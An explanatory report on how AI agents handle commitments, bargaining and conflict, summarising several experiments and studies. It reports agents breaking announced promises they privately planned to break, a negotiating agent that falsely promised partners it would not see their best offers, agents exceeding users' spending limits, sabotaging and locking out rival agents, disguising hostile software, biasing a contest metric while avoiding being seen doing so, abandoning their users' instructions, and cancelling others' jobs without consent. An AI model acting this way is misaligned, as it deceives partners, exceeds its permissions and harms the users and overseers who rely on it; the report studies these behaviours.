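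Signing first can still be a good gamble when the signature binds immediately. If the partner reciprocates with probability p, signing earns 3p on average and holding back earns 1, so signing is better when p is above 1/3. A selfish partner will reciprocate only if it would later lose at least the 2 points it gains by refusing (T−R). A fine is enough if its size times the chance of having to pay it is at least 2. Damage to the partner's reputation is enough if it expects to lose that much in other dealings. If the same two players keep meeting, and the signer never cooperates again after being exploited, the lost cooperation is enough when δ, the chance of another round, is at least 1/2. The same threshold deters permanent defection against tit for tat.

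A longer promise is riskier. If the signature binds for k rounds, the partner can take 5 points in each before the signer can react. This gains the partner 2 points a round, or 2(1−δᵏ)/(1−δ) in total. Afterwards it loses 2 points (R−P) a round, or 2δᵏ/(1−δ) in total, so it cooperates only if δᵏ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, the longest safe promise is six rounds.

An agent that signs first may not get good terms, even if it risks nothing by signing. If its partner can only accept or refuse, the partner should accept any contract that leaves it more than 1 point, so the first signer could add a payment to itself of almost 2 points. If the partner can answer with its own contract, it can demand the same payment for itself.

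*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) also distinguishes conditional commitments, which are enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma, from unconditional ones, which are not. An agent can make a conditional commitment alone, by binding itself to cooperate if the other has made the matching commitment. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), agents could also use existing human devices such as escrow, where a third party holds a payment until the conditions are met, and assurance contracts, which bind only when enough parties have joined. Agents that make conditional commitments on their own may have to reveal their strategies or source code to each other, according to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025). Devices like escrow and assurance contracts avoid this problem.

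*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments could also enable extortion and brinkmanship. An agent that commits first to a harsh demand is in the same position as an extortioner that has stopped adapting, and its partner can only give in or make both of them lose by refusing.

### How agents treat a partner that has gone first

No published experiment seems to have compared agents that sign first with agents that wait for the other side to sign. The nearest test is *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. In one condition, the prompt added that the other party had signed a binding agreement to take the cooperative action. Across six models, this raised the share of jointly best outcomes by only 3 percentage points, from 62 per cent. A recommendation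 from a trusted mediator raised it by 31 percentage points.

Signing made outcomes worse in Chicken, a game in which each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. When models were told that the other player had committed to swerving, they often went straight, and the collision rate rose from 6 to 38 per cent. The collisions are an artefact of the setup, because both players received this message and neither was bound. A real first signer would have swerved, avoiding the crash but leaving its partner with the better result. The models' readiness to take advantage of a partner they were told was bound is more worrying than the collisions.

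In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol trade with each other once. A seller could spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wanted the product, so after the seller paid to adapt it, the buyer could offer very little and the seller would still do better to accept. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and newer models seem to expect it. The table shows how often sellers adapted the product under three arrangements, with results from an earlier laboratory experiment on people.

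| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 41.5% | 0% |
| **Buyer may pay $15,000 or offer another price** | 67.2% | 0% |
| **Buyer may pay $15,000 or go without** | 90.9% | 100% |

The sellers were right to be cautious. When Yao and colleagues asked new buyer agents what they would pay for an adapted product, none offered more than $1,000. When Claude buyers were in the middle of their own game and had no contract, they offered enough to cover the seller's cost in 11 of 64 cases, but their average offer was still far too low to justify the investment. Removing either the instruction to maximise profit or the statement that the deal was a one-off made no difference.

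The two sides signed at the same time, so the experiment does not test the order of signing. It does show that a contract protects the party that goes first only if the other side cannot reopen the price. That party may have trouble getting such a contract. Each side earns $7,000 under the firm contract, but if the buyer can name a new price, the seller earns about nothing and the buyer about $10,000. The buyer therefore prefers the weaker contract, although it lowers their combined earnings by about $4,000.

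An unenforced promise protects even less, because agents disagree about what it means. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models plan privately, announce a move and then act, over ten rounds of six different games. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting gaps in payoff lasted all ten rounds. When agents broke their announcements in the conditions with the most deception, they had privately planned to do so over 90 per cent of the time. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another, so a good record in one setting is weak evidence of how a model will behave in the next.

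### Contracts that agents write themselves

In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let GPT-4 agents propose a payment that anyone who defected would owe the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents reached mutual cooperation after about one round, and their combined reward tripled. In a public goods game, they contributed fully in 80 per cent of runs. But in one run, an agent rejected the proposed contracts and kept its money, and the others began to copy it. In a harder game about harvesting apples, giving agents more freedom over the terms made them do worse.

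Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied richer contracts in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, using a benchmark called CT-Bench. Two agents, Red and Blue, cross a board of sixteen coloured squares from one corner to the opposite one. Entering a square uses up a chip of its colour, and each agent starts with 14 chips of its own colour, two green chips and none of the other agent's colour. Reaching the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and failing earns nothing. Agents can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves. Nothing enforces these promises, so an agent that can reach the goal without further help can abandon its partner.

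In the contract conditions, the agents first negotiated in free text for up to eight turns, with Red always opening. They could agree on three kinds of contract:

- A *formal square contract* lists squares and who pays for each. Another language model, the judge, turned the agreed terms into structured data, and a program made the payments automatically.
- A *natural-language square contract* covers the same matter, but the judge reread the whole negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement applied.
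- A *formal points contract* gives one player some of the other's 20 points when the other reaches the goal.

Wyse and colleagues tested six models, mostly against copies of themselves, and told them to care only about their own scores. A formal contract took effect only if both agents accepted the final text, so proposing one was safe in the same way as the first version of the deal above. The joint score is a percentage of the highest possible.

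| | Contracts agreed | Both reached the goal | Joint score | Informal promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | – | 60% | 77% | 32% |
| **Formal, squares** | 80% | 79% | 89% | 29% |
| **Natural language, squares** | 87% | 57% | 75% | 33% |
| **Formal, points** | 92% | 62% | 78% | 30% |

The last column covers only informal promises, because the program carried out the formal contracts. Contracts hardly changed how often agents broke these promises. The formal square contract worked because agents needed 38 per cent fewer informal promises than without a contract. Models also differed widely. Without a contract, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 per cent of its promises and Qwen3-30B broke 94 per cent.

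Natural-language contracts made agents less successful on boards where each needed two chips from the other. Both agents reached the goal on 46 per cent of these boards, compared with 61 per cent without any contract. The judge's mistakes were too rare to explain the drop, with only three in 1,155 approved moves. Natural-language and formal contracts both covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so agents still had to trade for the rest. But agents with natural-language contracts proposed less than half as many further deals as those with formal ones, often because they thought the contract had settled the matter.

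### A contract as insurance

Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with other models on the boards where each side needed help. These are the average scores, with the agent that opened the negotiation named first:

| | No contract | Formal square contract |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 and Haiku** | 69.5, 60.5 | 60.0, 60.0 |
| **Haiku and GPT-4.1** | 63.0, 70.5 | 60.8, 59.0 |
| **GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-30B** | 0.0, 8.0 | 54.0, 47.2 |
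| **Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1** | 51.5, 3.2 | 65.2, 48.5 |

When Qwen opened and there was no contract, GPT-4.1 kept 34 of its 43 promises and Qwen kept 6 of 102. Qwen used GPT-4.1's help to finish and then stopped cooperating. Against Qwen, GPT-4.1 scored about 50 points more with a contract than without one. Against Haiku, which kept every promise, it scored about 10 points less with a contract.

For GPT-4.1, the contract works like insurance and is worth having if more than about 17 per cent of partners behave like Qwen and the rest like Haiku. An agent that knows its partner well could reasonably do without a contract.

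### Unequal positions and pressure

On half the boards in CT-Bench, Red could reach the goal alone and Blue could not. Without a contract, no pair of agents on these boards found a deal that left both better off than playing alone; with contracts, only 6 to 10 per cent did. The formal square contract raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent but brought Red no significant gain, so a selfish Red had little reason to sign. Red could have asked for better terms in return, yet about half of these contracts assigned each player the same number of squares.

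Points contracts made it easier to demand payment, and the results were often lopsided. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, only one player received any points from the other. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded all 20 of Blue's points in exchange for one chip. Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18.

Wyse and colleagues measured pressure by having a model label the tactics in each negotiation. When Red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer on an unequal board, the points contract promised Red 7.4 points more than Red gave. Players who cited a deadline gained 1.3 points on boards where both sides needed help, but on unequal boards they usually promised more than they received. The tactics may not have caused these gains, because agents chose their own tactics and may have issued ultimatums when they were already in a strong position. The promised points also depended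 on the partner reaching the goal, and points contracts hardly increased how often both players reached it.

More information helped the stronger side. When GPT-4.1 agents could see each other's position and chips, Red's net gain from a points contract was 12.9, up from 5.1 when they could not. People who extorted their partners also did better when those partners could see more of their past behaviour.

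The experiment did not test the order of signing, but the order of proposing may have mattered. Red, which proposed first, secured around 60 per cent of the points in points contracts even on boards where neither side had an advantage, while square contracts stayed close to an even split. Making the first proposal may help when dividing a sum, as it does in haggling over a price.

### What a contract cannot foresee

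A CT-Bench contract can list every square on the board, but contracts for real work leave things out. Suppose a contract makes both players cooperate, which earns them 3 points each, but nobody can verify how hard they try. Extra effort takes 1 point from a player and gives its partner 2. If both make the effort, they earn 4 each, but each does better by withholding it, so selfish players stay at 3. Fines and bonuses can't help if they can't be tied to effort, because they would be the same whether or not a player tried hard.

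Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, generalise this point. In their model, a contract's terms can depend on which group of possible states of the world has occurred, but not on which state within that group. They assume that under every available contract, with positive probability, a state occurs in which no combination of choices that maximises the players' total payoff is a Nash equilibrium for selfish players. Even the best equilibrium in such a state earns less than the maximum total, so the expected total under any contract is also below the maximum.

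The proof depends mainly on this assumption, which is reasonable when effort is hidden but fails when a contract can cover every relevant fact or offer unlimited payments for the right outcome. Huang and colleagues also show that the loss disappears if agents care enough about the total. In the example, extra effort lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the total by 1, so a player makes the effort if it values a point of the total at least as much as one of its own.

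Their experiments gave five models a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort. The table shows how often, on average, the pair reached the best joint outcome:

| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximise your own payoff** | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| **None** | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| **Maximise the total** | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Selfish agents with an enforced contract did what could be checked and saved effort on the rest. They cooperated in 82 per cent of games but reached the best outcome in only about 40 per cent. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers need to build agents that care about others' welfare. However, models that were not instructed to care about others did nearly as well once they had a contract, even an unenforced one, which weakens that conclusion. Discussion alone may have caused part of this improvement,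 since the games without a contract allowed no communication. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a single selfish agent can exploit agents that care about others and bring cooperation down.

The agents also drafted contracts poorly. In a second experiment, groups of agents shared a fishing pond and could vote for a contract. Unenforced contracts raised the total catch, but enforced ones did not, even when the pond refilled at a known rate and a good contract was possible. The agents set catch limits far below what the pond could sustain, and revised a wasteful contract in only 12 per cent of the rounds when one was in force. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28 per cent of rounds.

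### When signing weakens reciprocity

Enforcement may also reduce cooperation. Huang and colleagues ran the hidden-effort test on the stag hunt too, a game in which cooperating is best if the partner also cooperates. Among models that weren't told whose payoff to maximise, the best joint outcome was less common with enforced contracts than with unenforced ones in nine of ten comparisons. Most of the differences are small relative to the margins of error, and mistakes in turning the agreements into code could explain some of them. Another possible explanation is reciprocity, since a partner who cooperates because a contract requires it has shown little goodwill.

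Jang, Patel and Dufwenberg (2016), in *Co-Financing Agreements and Reciprocity*, model a related effect. Four players each decide whether to invest in a shared project. Investing costs 10 and gives every player 9, including the investor. Each player therefore saves 1 by not investing, but if all four invest, each earns 26. Before deciding, players can sign a binding agreement to split the cost of any investments that signatories make. Players also want to return kindness. A player's kindness to another is the amount it gives them minus the midpoint of the most and the least it could have given.

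If one of the four players stays out, the other three still share costs and invest, so each of them gets 17, only 9 less than the 26 they would get if everyone signed and invested. Taking part therefore counts as 4.5 points of kindness, no more than it would without an agreement to sign.

Now suppose nobody signs, and the players informally understand that all will invest unless someone signs. A single signature would then end all investment and reduce everyone's payoff from 26 to 0. Leaving the agreement unsigned and investing counts as 13 points of kindness, so the players resist the temptation to save 1 point even if reciprocity matters to them only about a third as much.

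Jang and colleagues prove that for projects with high enough returns and at least four players, full investment is possible under the unsigned deal but not under the deal that everyone signs, provided the players' concern for reciprocity falls within a certain range. The result depends on the players expecting one signature to ruin the project, which would be a strange expectation for agents unless they had discussed it. The agreement also only shares costs, without obliging anyone to invest. A contract that directly requires both parties to cooperate, like the one in the first example, works without their goodwill for the actions it covers. Goodwill matters for whatever the contract leaves out, such as hidden effort, where an agent that insists on a signature could lose some of the cooperation it would have received on trust.

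## Warm and dominant bargaining agents

Hard bargaining is most likely to succeed in a one-off deal, because the seller has no future business to lose and the buyer has no later round in which to retaliate. A binding contract protects the weaker side only after the two have agreed on terms, so it doesn't help while they are still bargaining.

### A tournament of prompts

The largest test of hard and friendly bargaining between agents is a competition that MIT researchers modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries, who wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o mini, so only the instructions differed. Entrants could practise on sample scenarios, but their prompts had to work for either side of deals the entrants had not seen. The researchers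 also told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely on the entrant's advice.

In the first round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other in both roles, for 180,098 negotiations in all. In the table and chair scenarios, any gain for one side was a loss for the other. The contracts covered several issues that the two sides valued differently, so both could gain by trading concessions.

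In the chair deal, the buyer knew it could get a similar chair from a store for $120, and the seller knew it could sell to a store for $40. Any price in between left both better off and split a gain of $80 between them. Without a deal, each side gained nothing in the price scenarios and 500 points in the contract scenarios, where the maximum was 3,500.

Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant firmness in pursuing one's own needs. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of scores agreed fairly well. Dominance here is much milder than coercion, since an agent can make an ambitious first offer or mention a better alternative without threatening anyone.

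### Share of the deal and chance of a deal

An agent's average earnings are its deal rate multiplied by its average gain per deal, so a hard bargainer can do better in each deal and still earn less. Suppose two sellers each meet 100 buyers of the same chair. These numbers are invented:

| | Deals | Seller's gain per deal | Seller's total | Buyers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard seller** | 50 | $50 | $2,500 | $1,500 |
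| **Friendly seller** | 75 | $38 | $2,850 | $3,150 |

The hard seller would have to gain $57 per deal to catch up. It looks like the better negotiator only if you count just the signed deals.

The next table gives the real results, as the difference in an agent's earnings that the researchers' regressions predict between a prompt scoring 0 and one scoring 100. It covers all attempts first, then completed deals only. Brackets mark differences that could easily be due to chance.

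| | Warmth, all attempts | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all attempts | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Used table** | +$12 | −$12 | (−$2) | (+$1) |
| **Used chair** | +$6 | (−$2) | +$6 | +$8 |
| **Employment contract** | +223 points | −66 points | (+52 points) | +56 points |
| **Rental contract** | +452 points | −179 points | (−33 points) | (+20 points) |

Warm agents usually earned less per deal, but they reached more deals and so earned more over all attempts in every scenario. On average, agents reached a deal in 63 to 75 per cent of negotiations, depending on the scenario. In the contract scenarios, the deal rate inferred from the figures was a little over 20 percentage points higher for the warmest prompts than for the coldest.

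The evidence that dominance loses deals is much weaker than the evidence that coldness does. Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominant agents' tendency to create impasses offset some of their gains, but in their main results dominance had no significant effect on the deal rate in any scenario. It did lengthen conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal. In the chair scenario, dominance brought a small profit even after counting the failed negotiations.

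Warm agents also created more joint value and left their partners more satisfied, almost entirely because they closed more deals. A signed employment contract was worth about 4,300 points to the pair regardless of who negotiated it, while an impasse was worth 1,000. Dominance lowered the joint value of a signed contract by less than 1 per cent. Satisfaction, which language models rated on the agents' behalf, hardly varied among agents that had reached a deal.

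An agent gained more from its partner's warmth than from its own. In the table negotiations, an agent gained $27 more with the warmest partners than with the coldest, while its own warmth gained it $12. A friendly agent makes a deal more likely for both sides but concedes some of the price, so much of the benefit goes to the other agent's owner.

All these effects are small compared with the variation between negotiations, and warmth and dominance together explain at most about 1 per cent of the variation in earnings. Entrants also chose their own style, so the warm prompts may have been better in other ways. At least one of the cold prompts, called Loser, only told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible.

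### A friendly tone and a hard offer

Vaccaro and colleagues compare warmth to the niceness that Axelrod found in his successful programs. The comparison is loose, because a nice program never defects first, whereas a warm agent may only sound friendly. Therapist 2.0, which scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, was prompted to put building rapport above everything else, but also to open with an extreme demand and use whatever its partner revealed to get a better price. In one match, it sold a chair for $126, with a small cushion included, to a buyer that could have bought a similar chair for $120. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that the agent did well at reaching deals, claiming and creating value, and satisfying its partners.

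The Art of the Deal, which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, came closer to coercion. Its instructions were to lie, bluff, and force concessions with ultimatums or threats. In one match, the buyer offered $125 and later $120. Either price would have given the seller at least the whole $80 gain, but the seller held out for $140 and the buyer left for the store. According to MIT Sloan, other agents walked away so often that The Art of the Deal struggled to claim value. It had little to threaten them with because a partner that refused could still use its alternative.

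Deception worked better than threats. The agent Inject+Voss asked its partners to list their planned offers, including their best and final one, and falsely assured them it would not see the answers. One buyer that had opened at $100 revealed it would go to $120, and Inject+Voss immediately accepted that price. Inject+Voss came second in value claimed but ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for partner satisfaction. The overall winner, NegoMate, reasoned through both sides' priorities and its own limits before negotiating. It earned the most points in the contract scenarios and came second in partner satisfaction.

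Several of these results depended on weak opponents. A competent buyer would not offer $125 when it could pay $120 elsewhere. Newer models bargain better. In *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark led by researchers at Yale, several agents matched or exceeded top business-school students on cases from negotiation courses. Differences between models may also matter more than differences in style. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books for employees, and Anthropic then re-ran the markets dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

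Yale has since announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations between five leading models, examining which model comes out ahead and why. The announcement, as reported in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), does not identify the models, the winner, the successful tactics or whether buyers or sellers did better. It therefore does not yet show whether pressure gets better results between stronger agents.

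### When a take-it-or-leave-it demand works

In the ultimatum game, a responder that refuses the proposer's split gets nothing, so it lacks the alternative that protected the chair buyer. A responder that cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer facing one can keep nearly everything. But human proposers offer slightly more than 40 per cent on average, and most often half, and human responders frequently reject very low offers.

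Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models what share they would offer and the smallest share they would accept. The sums ranged from $10 to $10,000, and the prompts varied whether each side was a person or an AI. The first two columns below give the averages. The last is a rough calculation of what a proposer would earn if it met all six models equally often and always offered the share in the second column. It treats each model's average minimum as fixed.

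| | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share | Proposer's average earnings from offering that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini** | 8% | 0.2% | 17% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 44% | 10% | 30% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 23% | 12% | 44% |
| **DeepSeek-R1 32B** | 33% | 16% | 56% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 68% | 36% | 53% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 62% | 47% | 53% |

Only GPT-5 mini accepts offers of almost nothing. A proposer that doesn't know which model it faces earns the most by offering 16 per cent, although a third of those offers are rejected. An offer of 47 per cent is never rejected and earns nearly as much. A proposer that knows which model it faces can earn far more by offering GPT-5 mini very little and Mistral almost half.

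Whether a model would refuse an offer also depended on the situation. The small Llama model demanded at least half, except when it played for itself against another AI and accepted small amounts. DeepSeek and Gemma accepted smaller shares when the sum was larger. When the larger Llama played for itself against another AI, its minimum share instead rose from close to zero for $10 to about half for $10,000.

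A model can give bad advice even about bargaining with a copy of itself. DeepSeek advised human proposers to offer an AI about 10 per cent, but when it received offers from people, the minimum it would accept was on average higher than that at every stake. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that a user who followed its advice against another copy of DeepSeek would have earned nothing.

The models' stated reasons suggest that much of their generosity is meant to avoid refusal. Mistral, for example, suggested giving an AI $9 out of $10 to make sure it accepted. But a model that responds to this risk should offer less when its partner cannot refuse. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested this in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* by comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the partner must accept any offer. Only five of ten models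 offered more in the ultimatum game.

Araujo and Uhlig's models stated a minimum in advance and never had to turn down an actual offer, so the experiment may overstate how firmly they would refuse. Shopping agents have already broken their users' spending limits. In one test described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an agent paid $900 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, although the user wanted to spend $500. Owners can reduce this risk by having ordinary software block any payment above the limit, so that a pushy seller gains nothing by persuading the agent to exceed it.

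### Bargaining with the same partner again

Refusing a bad offer makes more sense when the same two agents will bargain again. Suppose they divide $100 in every round, the proposer offers $x, and another round follows each one with probability δ. Accepting every time earns the responder x/(1−δ). If one refusal would make the proposer offer $50 from then on, refusing earns nothing now and 50δ/(1−δ) later. The responder should therefore refuse any offer below 50δ, which is $45 at δ = 0.9. In a one-off game, δ is zero and the responder should accept anything.

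Even if a single refusal has only a one-in-ten chance of changing the proposer's offers, a responder with δ = 0.9 should still refuse anything below about $24. But against a proposer that will never change, refusing only loses money, as it does against a fixed extortion strategy.

A dissatisfied partner can also do more harm when the two sides will meet again. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan, and a supplier that feels cheated can raise its next price or sell to someone else. Inject+Voss would probably lose its advantage once its partners remembered what it had done with their best offers. Therapist 2.0 might keep more of its advantage because its partners were satisfied, unless they later compared the price with the store's.

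Neither the MIT competition nor the ultimatum-game study tested bargaining between agents that remember earlier rounds. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only one-off negotiations, although the same agents met more than once, and suggest repeated bargaining between agents with memory as a next step. Araujo and Uhlig cleared the model's context before every answer. Some of their models still cited tit for tat to justify a generous offer, which makes sense only if there is another round. A direct test could give the MIT agents a record of their earlier deals and let them choose whom to bargain with next. It would need to measure each agent's total earnings and the business it lost when partners stopped coming back.

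## Agents with conflicting tasks: force and truce

In the bargaining experiments, the worst an agent could do to its partner was walk away. Agents that work on the same computer can also use force. With the right permissions, an agent can shut a rival out of the machine, stop the rival's programs or undo the rival's work.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic tested how agents use this power in the same August 2026 research that found agents defecting together. Each run used three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to rewrite the same Python software, which ran on a fourth machine, but one had to move it to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. At the start, none of them knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

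The instructions did not mention rivals, but the tasks were incompatible, so an agent that installed its own version undid another agent's work. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work. They locked rivals out, repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and disguised hostile software as something harmless or as another agent's work. The sabotage became more aggressive over time.

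Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- *Force*: one agent settles the conflict by taking away the others' access.
- *Passivity*: all but one of the agents give up and refuse to take part.
- *Truce*: all the agents agree on a resolution, either by standing down or in some other way.
- *Unsettled*: the conflict is still going on when the four hours are up.

Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98 per cent).

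### How the truces began

A truce became possible when an agent realised that the others were following conflicting instructions rather than simply being hostile. In many of these runs, the agents then removed their malicious software, apologised, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. They left these messages in notes attached to their code changes, or in text files where the others would find them. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly".

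In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done, and the run ended in a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces in its chart, so the 98 per cent for Mythos 5 includes runs in which an agent used force. Anthropic says that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict, and concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and may just use force sooner.

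One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access and called the idea "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but it also reasoned that the alternative might be an endless fight that left the software unusable. A lockout could therefore be a way to stop the damage before talking. It could also be a way to gain leverage, since the agent can set terms for letting its rivals back in. An agent that restores access before agreeing on terms gives up that leverage, which a coercer would not do. Telling these cases apart would require comparing the terms of truces that followed a lockout with the terms of those that did not, and Anthropic reports no such comparison.

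### Retaliation against an imagined enemy

The feuds resemble the retaliation that follows an accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players, but here no agent had made a mistake, since each was doing what its user had asked. An agent that finds its work overwritten can't tell from that alone whether the other agent is hostile or has a different assignment, and these agents assumed hostility.

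Their retaliation was also harsher than tit for tat's, because the agents answered interference with something worse. It was harder to stop too, since a program left running to shut down a rival's work keeps doing so after the rival stops fighting. When agents disguised their attacks, it was also hard for the others to know who was attacking them or whether the attacks had ended.

An apology can repair some of this by making clear who was at fault, which players of contrite tit for tat cannot do without messages. An agent can explain what it did and why in a note such as "I replaced your version because my user asked for Rust." It therefore seems sensible for agents that can leave each other notes to find out who else is working on a machine before treating interference as an attack.

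Standing down alone is riskier with three agents than with two, because the other two may carry on fighting while the one that stopped has left its work unprotected. In a two-agent conflict, either agent can end the fight by stopping. The truces show that the others often did agree to stop, but they were copies of the same model. Copies tend to act alike, so an agent that is ready to make peace probably faces two others that are nearly ready too. A Mythos 5 agent that stood down against two Opus 4.6 agents might have lost. Anthropic describes no runs that mixed models, so the experiment has no equivalent of tit for tat meeting a permanent defector.

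Anthropic's experiment also had no score equivalent to the points in a tournament. Anthropic recorded how and when the conflicts ended, but gives no figures for how much of its task each agent completed or how long the software kept working, so we can't tell whether force or reconciliation earned more. Agents of every model turned to sabotage early on, so none of them tried trusting first. The results suggest that communication helps agents get out of a feud, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an agent that never retaliated would have done well.

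The figures also can't show how often agents will fight like this in practice. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers built in the conflict and gave the agents full control of the shared machine, and calls this combination rare in normal use. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the test, but does not describe the cases.

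### What a truce leaves undone

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by agreeing to compare how well the software performed in each language and keep the winner. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents handed over the code and abandoned their users' instructions.

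The commentary objects that the delegation fails even when such a truce succeeds. Two of the three users lost what they had asked for through an agreement they had no part in. A truce in which every agent stands down may be worse by this standard, because it can leave all three tasks undone.

This is a serious objection, but it applies to the other endings too. Because the tasks were incompatible, no ending could give more than one user the language they wanted. A lockout or a contest can satisfy one user if the winning agent finishes the job. A fight that never settles probably satisfies none. Counting completed tasks would therefore rank force equal to the contest and above standing down.

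That count leaves out who makes the choice. When the agents stand down and ask a human, the users get back a machine free of sabotage and can still decide together which language they want, for reasons that no agent may know about. The contest stopped the fighting, and the losers kept their word although nothing visibly forced them to. But it is harder to defend, because it chose a language by a standard that the users had not set and that one agent had tried to bias. Agreement between agents can also harm people outside it, as in Anthropic's pricing game, where the agents colluded.

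The commentary recommends setting some rules that the agents cannot negotiate. Working agents should not have full control of a shared machine, conflicting instructions should stop the work and go to a human, and something other than the agents' consensus should determine whether a task is complete. Removing full control would have prevented most of the lockouts but would not, on its own, have prevented the original conflict, because agents with permission to install their own version could still have replaced each other's.

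### Sharing a resource without a fight

Anthropic's agents had goals that could not all be met, but agents with different users more often compete for something they could share, such as a budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 such scenarios. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users, with a team, in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

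The scenarios came from four settings, three of which appear in the table. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers had to get their corrections into a shared program before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, and success meant booking the patient in time and finding a new appointment for whoever lost theirs. The table gives the clinic's success rate and, for the other two, the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible.

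| | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| **Release deadline** | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| **Clinic** | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, groups placed a joint food order or made a joint booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the teams did.

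Much of the loss came from agents that did too little. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. For GPT-5.6-sol, one of two OpenAI models in the study, it fell from 82 to 25 per cent.

The OpenAI and Alibaba agents used force, cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 did this 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

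This is the closest either study comes to showing that force helps. It could help because the budget could not cover every job, so cancelling an unimportant one freed resources for more important work. But the score was for the whole group, and the user whose job was cancelled may have got nothing. Many agents in these teams did nothing, while those that interfered were at least active, so the higher scores may partly reflect activity rather than interference. Paliskara and colleagues did not randomly assign agents to interfere, and they relied on a Claude model to judge whether the other agent had consented, without checking its judgements against people's.

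In the group orders, an agent could easily mistake carelessness for ill will. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the user's request, such as removing the dish they wanted. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but agents often checked out before their messages came in. As a result, the request was in the text the agent was working from when it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. The order matched the request in 56 to 68 per cent of those runs, compared with 19 to 36 per cent of the others. A reciprocator that retaliated against every ignored request would often have punished an agent that had not seen it.

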